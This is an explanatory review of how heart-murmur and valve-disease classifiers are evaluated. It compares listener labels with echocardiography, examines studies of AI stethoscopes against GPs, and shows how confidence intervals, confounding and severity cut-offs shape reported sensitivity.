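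The last method uses the proportion of listeners who gave each answer as the label, often called a soft label. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) favours this because majority voting hides disagreement that a classifier could learn from. If two of three listeners hear a murmur, a classifier that gives a murmur a probability of 67% has predicted the split in their opinions, but it looks less accurate against the majority label than one that gives a probability of 100%. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes versions of the AUC and other scores that can use soft labels directly.

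Three listeners give only a crude estimate of how much experts disagree. If 40% of cardiologists would report a murmur, there is a 22% chance that none of the three reports it and a 6% chance that all of them do. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) notes that asking several experts about every new case is costly, and instead trains a model to predict how much they would disagree. A soft label also can't show whether a listener who reported no murmur missed it or judged it too faint to report.

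The safest choice for a new dataset is to store each listener's answer and grade separately. Researchers can then calculate a vote, an average or a spread, and discuss only the recordings that need it.

### Human heart sounds

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had several experts relabel a collection of human heart sounds and then retrained classifiers on the new labels. The closest is the study by Bao and colleagues, in which two cardiologists judged 40 real clips as part of a test of artificial sounds, but nobody used their answers as new labels.

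*Towards Automatic Heart Murmur Characterization from Multi-spot Phonocardiograms* (2026) still relies on the original CirCor labels, using them to train classifiers to describe a murmur's quality, shape and other features in 735 patients. The rarest class, murmurs that fade as they go on, has only 13 patients. If the one physiologist who labelled CirCor got two of those patients wrong, 15% of the class would be mislabelled.

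Some evidence suggests that findings in dogs apply to people. McDonald, Novo Matos and colleagues (2024), in *A machine‐learning algorithm to grade heart murmurs*, tested a murmur detector trained only on human recordings on 756 dogs. Its AUC against the examining cardiologist's labels was 0.870, and rose to 0.926 after further training on dogs. As in people, soft murmurs were the hardest to detect. The retrained version found 72% of them and over 97% of the moderate ones.

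So murmurs sound similar enough in dogs and humans for a classifier to transfer between them, but relabelling CirCor could help classifiers much less than relabelling the dog recordings seemed to. Every dog in the relabelling study had a murmur from the same disease, and the classifiers only had to grade it, whereas CirCor's physiologist had to decide whether a child had a murmur at all. The vets' labels also came from several clinics, while CirCor's came from one person, who may have been more consistent.

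An easy way to start would be to recheck the patients for whom most entries contradicted the label, as the 2022 prizewinners suggested. If experts corrected only those labels, however, scores would rise partly because of how the cases were chosen, since each correction would make the answer most entries gave right instead of wrong. Experts would also need to recheck a random sample of the other patients, without knowing which group each patient came from.

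## Evaluations that use echocardiography instead of listeners

Labels from listeners record only what people heard, no matter how many experts relabel a recording. An echocardiogram shows the valve itself, so a classifier tested against it can get credit for detecting a diseased valve that every listener missed, and disagreement between listeners no longer limits the score. But the recording may not contain enough information to predict the echocardiogram result, because some diseased valves make no audible murmur and many healthy hearts have one.

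### Silent disease and innocent murmurs

*Heart murmurs in the general population* (Davidsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems in 2,082 adults from the Tromsø survey. All had an echocardiogram, and GPs classified their heart-sound recordings without seeing the echocardiogram results. The study defined significant valve disease as at least mild narrowing of the aortic valve, or at least a moderate leak of the aortic or mitral valve.

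| Echocardiogram | People | Share with a murmur |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant valve disease | 392 | 35.5% |
| Aortic stenosis, mild or worse | 45 | 100% |
| Leaking aortic valve, moderate or worse | 148 | 43.2% |
| Mitral regurgitation, moderate or worse | 286 | 29.4% |
| No significant valve disease | 1,690 | 20.6% |

A classifier that perfectly reproduced these GPs' murmur labels would have a sensitivity of only 35.5% and a specificity of 79.4% for significant disease. It would be especially poor at finding mitral regurgitation, because murmurs were nearly as common in people without the condition (22.4%) as in people with it.

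This limit differs from the ceiling that label errors impose, because it remains even if every disease label is correct. Suppose a share s of the diseased patients sound exactly like healthy people, and a classifier judges everyone else perfectly, including which murmurs are innocent. It ranks every audible case above every healthy person but can only guess about the silent ones, so its AUC is

(1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2

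If the disease made no sound in the 64.5% of diseased patients in whom the GPs heard no murmur, the best possible AUC in Tromsø would be about 0.68.

A microphone would probably have picked up signs of disease in some of them, since the GPs may have missed faint murmurs and a classifier can use signs other than murmurs. Davidsen and colleagues, for example, report that the second heart sound was inaudible in about half the people with severe aortic stenosis and about 1% of the others. The 100% for aortic stenosis is also uncertain, because in the slightly different selection of people that Waaler and colleagues used, the GPs had heard no murmur in four of those with the condition.

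The significance of a murmur also depends on the patient. According to Davidsen and colleagues, a murmur had a 10% chance of indicating significant disease in a woman under 70 who had never had a heart attack, and a 67% chance in a man of 70 or over who had. A classifier that receives age, sex and medical history could therefore score higher without analysing sound any better.

### How well doctors detect valve disease

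The most familiar figure for doctors' accuracy comes from OxVALVE, a British study that used echocardiography to screen older people for valve disease. In a substudy of 251 people over 65 without symptoms or known valve disease, one of two experienced GPs listened to each person's heart. Their sensitivity for significant disease was 44% and specificity was 69%.

Only 36 of the 251 had significant disease, and the GPs found about 16 of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from roughly 30% to 60%. The GPs also wrongly flagged about 67 of the other 215. About 19% of the people they flagged had significant disease, compared with 14% of the whole group, so the examination added little.

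The 44% is the GPs' sensitivity for detecting disease, so a GP who listened to a silent leak and correctly heard no murmur still counted as having missed a case. People sometimes misquote the figure as the traditional stethoscope's sensitivity for detecting murmurs, as Hardner (2026) does in the trade-magazine article *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection*.

Cardiologists may not do much better than GPs. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a review, reports that cardiologists who judged recordings had slightly higher specificity than the GPs but similarly low sensitivity. If specialists also miss more than half the cases, silent disease is probably a large part of the reason, although working from recordings may have worsened the cardiologists' performance.

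Other studies give very different figures. Davidsen, Andersen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 23 studies, published between 1967 and 2021, that compared doctors' listening with echocardiography or angiography (X-ray imaging with an injected dye). Sensitivity ranged from 30% to 100% and specificity from 28% to 100%. Most of the listeners were cardiologists or internal medicine doctors, and only two studies relied on GPs.

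The doctors' skill may have varied less than the sensitivities in the review. In Tromsø, the same few listeners had a sensitivity of 100% for aortic stenosis and 29% for mitral regurgitation, so a researcher could get almost any figure in the review's range by choosing different patients. An algorithm's sensitivity therefore can't be fairly compared with the 44% from OxVALVE unless the doctors and the algorithm judged the same people.

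### An algorithm trained on echocardiograms

McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*. They adapted the algorithm that won the 2022 murmur competition and trained it to predict significant valve disease. Their 1,767 patients came from British hospitals and primary care, and all had an echocardiogram. The definition of significant disease was much the same as in Tromsø but covered all four valves.

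The researchers built the algorithm in stages:

1. They first trained it to detect murmurs, using the public recordings from the 2016 and 2022 competitions.
2. They then trained it further on disease labels from 1,504 of their own patients, with a separate model for each position on the chest.
3. For each new patient, they took the highest probability from any position as the result.

The researchers tested the algorithm on the remaining 263 patients, whose data they had withheld until the end of the study. A University of Cambridge press release, *AI stethoscope can help spot ‘silent epidemic’ of heart valve disease*, says the team trained the algorithm directly on echocardiogram results rather than on murmurs. That describes only the second stage of training, so the algorithm may still reflect patterns it learned from listeners' labels in the first.

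In the test, the AUC was 0.83. At a threshold the researchers chose afterwards, sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 82%. Sensitivity varied greatly with the type and severity of disease.

| Disease | Sensitivity, test patients | Sensitivity, training patients (cross-validation) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe aortic stenosis | 98% of 41 | 98% of 132 |
| Moderate aortic stenosis | 89% of 19 | 85% of 72 |
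| Severe mitral regurgitation | 94% of 17 | 90% of 58 |
| Moderate mitral regurgitation | 75% of 36 | 50% of 176 |
| Moderate mitral regurgitation alone | 65% of 17 | 41% of 85 |
| Moderate leak of the aortic valve alone | 12% of 8 | 40% of 35 |

The results for severe disease are excellent. The larger training group gives the better estimate for a moderate leak in a single valve, and in that group the algorithm found only about 40% of these leaks. It also flagged 18% of people without significant disease, so its answer was informative but far from reliable. The algorithm still missed quiet leaks even though it was trained on disease labels.

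*Automatic Diagnosis of Left Valvular Heart Disease Based on Artificial Intelligence Stethoscope* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from China. The study used echocardiography as the reference for 514 patients and looked only at the aortic and mitral valves. In the test group, the AUC was 0.76, the sensitivity was 70% and the specificity was 74%.

### Fourteen GPs and the same recordings

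McDonald and colleagues also asked 14 GPs, with up to 28 years' experience, to predict from the test recordings whether each patient had significant valve disease, the same task the algorithm had. The GPs listened through headphones and knew only the patient's sex.

| | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 72% (65–79%) | 82% (74–89%) | 0.54 |
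| GPs | 62% (55–70%) | 64% (54–73%) | 0.26 |

The algorithm did better on both measures, so a difference in thresholds can't explain its lead. The GPs' figures are nominally based on a majority vote, but most patients had only one GP's answer, because the researchers divided the patients into 12 groups among 14 GPs, with only six patients common to all.

In the paper, the algorithm had a higher Youden's index than 13 of the 14 GPs and the same index as the other, although according to the press release it outperformed all of them. Each GP judged fewer than 30 patients, too few to rank individual GPs with any confidence.

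The GPs also disagreed among themselves. Two who heard the same 26 patients agreed on only 17, so their kappa was at most 0.38. One flagged nine more patients than the other, so all nine disagreements went the same way. This would happen if both ranked the patients similarly but one needed much less evidence to refer somebody. Among the six patients whom all 14 GPs heard, they generally agreed on three, including two with severe aortic stenosis, but disagreed on one with a severe leak of the aortic valve.

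Disease labels prevent one GP's threshold from defining the correct answer, though they don't make the GPs more consistent. The comparison is still limited because the GPs could not move the stethoscope or examine the patient, as the researchers acknowledge. The GPs also had no training on recordings with known diagnoses, whereas the algorithm had learned from 1,504 patients what significant disease sounded like in this collection.

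### Clues other than the valves

The algorithm could also have learned where a recording was made. In the full collection, 87% of patients with significant disease came from hospitals, compared with 32% of the others. A program that recognised hospital recordings, perhaps from background noise, and flagged all of them would have a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 68%. Its Youden's index would be 0.55, about the same as the algorithm's in the test.

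This shortcut is unlikely to explain most of the result. It would work less well on the test set, where a larger share of patients came from hospitals, and it would flag hospital patients with moderate leaks as often as those with severe ones. The algorithm's sensitivity was much lower for moderate mitral regurgitation than for severe, so the algorithm must have learned something about the disease. Scoring the algorithm on the hospital patients alone would show how much the setting helped.

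An irregular heartbeat is a more legitimate clue. Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, was present in 19% of patients with significant disease and 3% of the others. An algorithm that detected it could flag some patients whose valve disease made no sound. That could be useful in a clinic, but it wouldn't mean the algorithm had detected the leak itself.

The way the researchers collected the data may also have introduced bias. McDonald and colleagues report that the clinicians who made the recordings could know the patient's clinical results, and somebody who knows that a valve leaks may search longer for the place where the murmur is clearest. However, the researchers kept every recording, however noisy, which makes their test harder than many earlier ones. Two of the researchers are inventors on a patent application for parts of the algorithm, and one of them is also a director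 and shareholder of the company Biophonics.

In ordinary screening, the algorithm would raise more false alarms for each case it found than it did in the test, because a smaller share of people would have significant disease. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, about three fifths of the test patients had significant disease, compared with 14% in the OxVALVE substudy. Among 1,000 people like those in OxVALVE, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would find 101 of 140 cases and raise 155 false alarms, so about 39% of the people it flagged would have significant disease. The true percentage would probably be lower, because people who feel well usually have milder disease.

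### Counting only disease that someone can hear

Rancier, Israel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger advantage over doctors for Eko's digital stethoscope in *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening*. They recruited 357 people aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. Primary-care providers examined the participants with an ordinary stethoscope, and study coordinators then made digital recordings for Eko's software to analyse.

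| | Software | Primary-care examination |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.3% | 46.2% |
| Specificity | 86.9% | 95.6% |
| Cases found | 12 | 6 |

These percentages imply that only 13 patients counted as having the disease. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is therefore about 67% to 99% for the software and 23% to 71% for the examination. If the specificities cover the other 344 patients, the software raised about 45 false alarms and the examination about 15. The software found six more cases than the examination but raised about 30 more false alarms, a trade-off that may well be worthwhile if an echocardiogram is easy to get.

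The researchers compared the sensitivities with Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as if they came from different patients. A test that pairs each patient's two results would give a p-value of about 0.03 if the doctors also missed the one case that the software missed, and about 0.07 if they found it. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but with only 13 cases, one patient's result can determine whether it is statistically significant.

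Thirteen is also fewer than expected. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Significantly Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, says that one in ten adults over 65 has clinically significant valve disease, and the median age of the participants was 70. At that rate, about 36 of the 357 participants would have it. The study excluded anyone with a known murmur or valve disease, which would lower the number, but the reference standard probably lowered it too, because it combined echocardiography with a judgement about whether a murmur was audible. The earlier version says that its sensitivities were for "audible" valve disease, a word missing from the published title.

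A patient with a badly leaking valve and no audible murmur therefore did not count as a missed case for either the software or the doctors. MDedge's conference coverage of the earlier analysis, *AI-Aided Stethoscope Beats PCP in Detecting Valvular HD*, reports that the software identified 22 patients with moderate or worse disease. The software's sensitivity of 94.1% corresponds to 16 of 17 audible cases, so at least six of the 22 apparently had disease without a murmur the experts could hear.

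The effect on sensitivity could be large. Suppose that 36 of the 357 participants had significant disease, that only 13 of them had an audible murmur, and that the software and the doctors each flagged the other 23 only as often as they flagged healthy people. The software would then have found about 15 of the 36, or 42%, and the doctors about seven, or 19%. The software would still have done much better than the doctors, but it would have missed more than half of the cases. A press release from the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports the 92.3% sensitivity without mentioning that the murmur had to be audible.

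The doctors and the software did not have quite the same task either. According to MDedge, the cardiologists who decided whether a murmur was audible listened to the same digital recordings the software analysed, so a doctor who heard a murmur through an ordinary stethoscope got no credit if the recording missed it. MDedge also reports that Moshe Rancier, the study's lead author, carried out all the ordinary examinations himself. If so, the 46.2% is one doctor's score, and another doctor could have done much better or worse.

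Eko has a commercial interest in the result. HealthDay (2026) reports that several authors disclosed that they work or have worked for the company, and Hardner writes that the senior author is its director of medical affairs.

### An independent test of Eko's software

*External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform* (Roquemen-Echeverri et al., 2025) tested Eko's murmur software on 1,029 people at one American academic medical centre. Everyone had an echocardiogram straight after the recordings. The software's sensitivity for valve disease was 39.3% and its specificity was 82.3%.

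These figures can't be compared directly with the much higher 92.3%, because Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues counted valve disease whether or not it caused a murmur. Their result is very close to the sensitivity of 35.5% and specificity of 79.4% that the Tromsø GPs' murmur labels achieved against echocardiography. The patients and definitions differ, so the match may be partly chance. Still, software that recognised murmurs as well as careful listeners do would probably score about this low.

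The 39.3% also seems to count recordings instead of patients. Its confidence interval runs from 37.2% to 41.3%, which is too narrow for 1,029 people. Together with the interval for specificity, it implies about 3,300 separate results, close to the number of recordings that the software accepted as good enough to analyse (79% of 4,081). If so, a patient whose murmur was audible at only one of four positions could contribute one success and three failures.

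Doctors would normally refer a patient if the software found a murmur at any of the four positions. If its answers at all four were always the same, sensitivity and specificity per patient would stay at 39.3% and 82.3%. If the answers were independent, sensitivity would rise to 86% and specificity would fall to 46%. The real figures probably lie between these. The algorithm that McDonald and colleagues tested gave one answer per patient, so its 72% sensitivity can't be compared directly with the 39.3% sensitivity per position.

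The software did better on serious disease. For disease that was at least moderate-to-severe, its sensitivity was 88.9% for aortic stenosis, 75.0% for aortic regurgitation, 63.3% for mitral regurgitation and 62.5% for mitral stenosis, compared with 39.3% overall. Most of the missed disease must therefore have been milder or in other valves. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues conclude that the software can help to diagnose particular lesions but has limited use as a screening test for all valve disease.

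The journal later published a correction to the evaluation and, in August 2025, a response, *Reply to: Correction to external evaluation* (2025). Anyone who relies on the original figures should read both notices first. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* still gives the original 39% sensitivity, next to a figure of 86% for detecting pathological murmurs. The 39% is for detecting disease, so the two figures do not conflict.

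Only one of the three main evaluations gave people and software the same task and scored both against echocardiography alone.

| Study | Reference | What people did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | Echocardiography | Predicted disease from recordings | Predicted disease from the same recordings |
| Rancier and colleagues | Echocardiography plus an audible murmur | Examined patients with an ordinary stethoscope | Analysed digital recordings |
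| Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues | Echocardiography | No human comparison | Looked for murmurs in digital recordings |

### When two echocardiograms disagree

Clinicians also disagree when they use echocardiography, because they have to position the probe, choose the images and grade what they show. Mostafavi, Nojoomizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver Agreement in Transthoracic Echocardiography between Cardiology Residents and Attending Cardiologists*, studied 374 patients at a teaching hospital in Tehran. A resident (a doctor training in cardiology) scanned each patient and graded the valves. An attending cardiologist then repeated the scan during the same visit without seeing the resident's findings.

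Mostafavi and colleagues describe the agreement on most measures as good to excellent. For the grade of mitral regurgitation, kappa was 0.742, higher than most studies of listeners report for murmurs. But the agreement looks less reassuring when the grades are converted into yes-or-no disease labels. The table shows how many of the 350 patients with recorded grades would count as having significant disease.

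| Disease and cut-off | Attending cardiologists | Residents | Kappa across all grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitral regurgitation, moderate or worse | 24 | 7 | 0.742 |
| Leaking aortic valve, moderate or worse | 12 | 3 | 0.692 |
| Leaking tricuspid valve, moderate or worse | 21 | 9 | 0.706 |
| Narrowed mitral valve, mild or worse | 8 | 8 | 0.463 |

If the attending cardiologists were right, the residents found at most seven of the 24 patients with significant mitral regurgitation. Kappa for this yes-or-no label can't have been above 0.43. Kappa across all grades was much higher because most patients had mild regurgitation or none, and the two groups often agreed about those patients.

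The opposite happened with narrowed mitral valves. The attending cardiologists graded four as moderate and four as severe, while the residents graded none as severe, so kappa was low. Yet both groups counted eight patients as having at least mild narrowing, and if these were the same eight, their yes-or-no labels would match perfectly. The reliability of a disease label therefore depends on the cut-off, and kappa for the full grading scale can be a poor measure of it.

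A cut-off produces unreliable labels when many patients are close to it. Suppose a mitral leak counts as moderate at 30 millilitres of blood per heartbeat or more, and measurements vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 millilitres. A patient with a true leak of 28 millilitres would get the label "moderate" 34% of the time, and two independent measurements would give different labels 45% of the time. For a patient with a true leak of 15 millilitres, the label would almost never change. In the Tehran study, the attending cardiologists graded 43 patients "mild to moderate", just below the cut-off, and only 24 above it.

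The gap between residents and attending cardiologists probably overstates the errors in a research dataset. The residents were still training, and most of the patients were in intensive or coronary care, where good images are harder to obtain. McDonald and colleagues used qualified staff, and a central laboratory that reviewed a sample of their echocardiograms found the grades generally consistent between hospitals. But neither study measured how often two fully trained specialists, working independently, would give the same patient different labels.

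In McDonald's collection, the worst valve problem was mild in 603 patients and moderate in 409. If such errors had put a tenth of the patients in each grade into the other, at most about 100 of the 1,767 disease labels would be wrong, or just under 6%. The algorithm matched the label for about 76% of test patients. By this rough calculation, correcting the labels would raise its accuracy only to about 79% if its errors were independent of the label errors. The labels would have to be much worse than this to account for most of its mistakes, so quiet or silent disease is the likelier explanation.

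Echocardiography is less likely than a second listener to share a listener's errors, but its errors are not fully independent of them. Mostafavi and colleagues found lower agreement in patients with obesity, and in the OxVALVE substudy listening also appeared less useful in people who were overweight. In McDonald's study, the staff who performed the echocardiograms could know what a colleague had heard. If knowing about a loud murmur led them to grade a borderline leak as moderate, the disease label would depend partly on a listener.

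The severity cut-off for disease also affects an algorithm's sensitivity, even when every echocardiographic measurement is correct. Among McDonald's training patients, the algorithm detected 90% of severe mitral regurgitation cases and 50% of moderate ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 90% if only severe cases count as disease, but 60% if moderate cases count too. A hospital with a higher proportion of severe cases could report a higher combined figure for the same algorithm, so sensitivities need to be compared separately for each grade.
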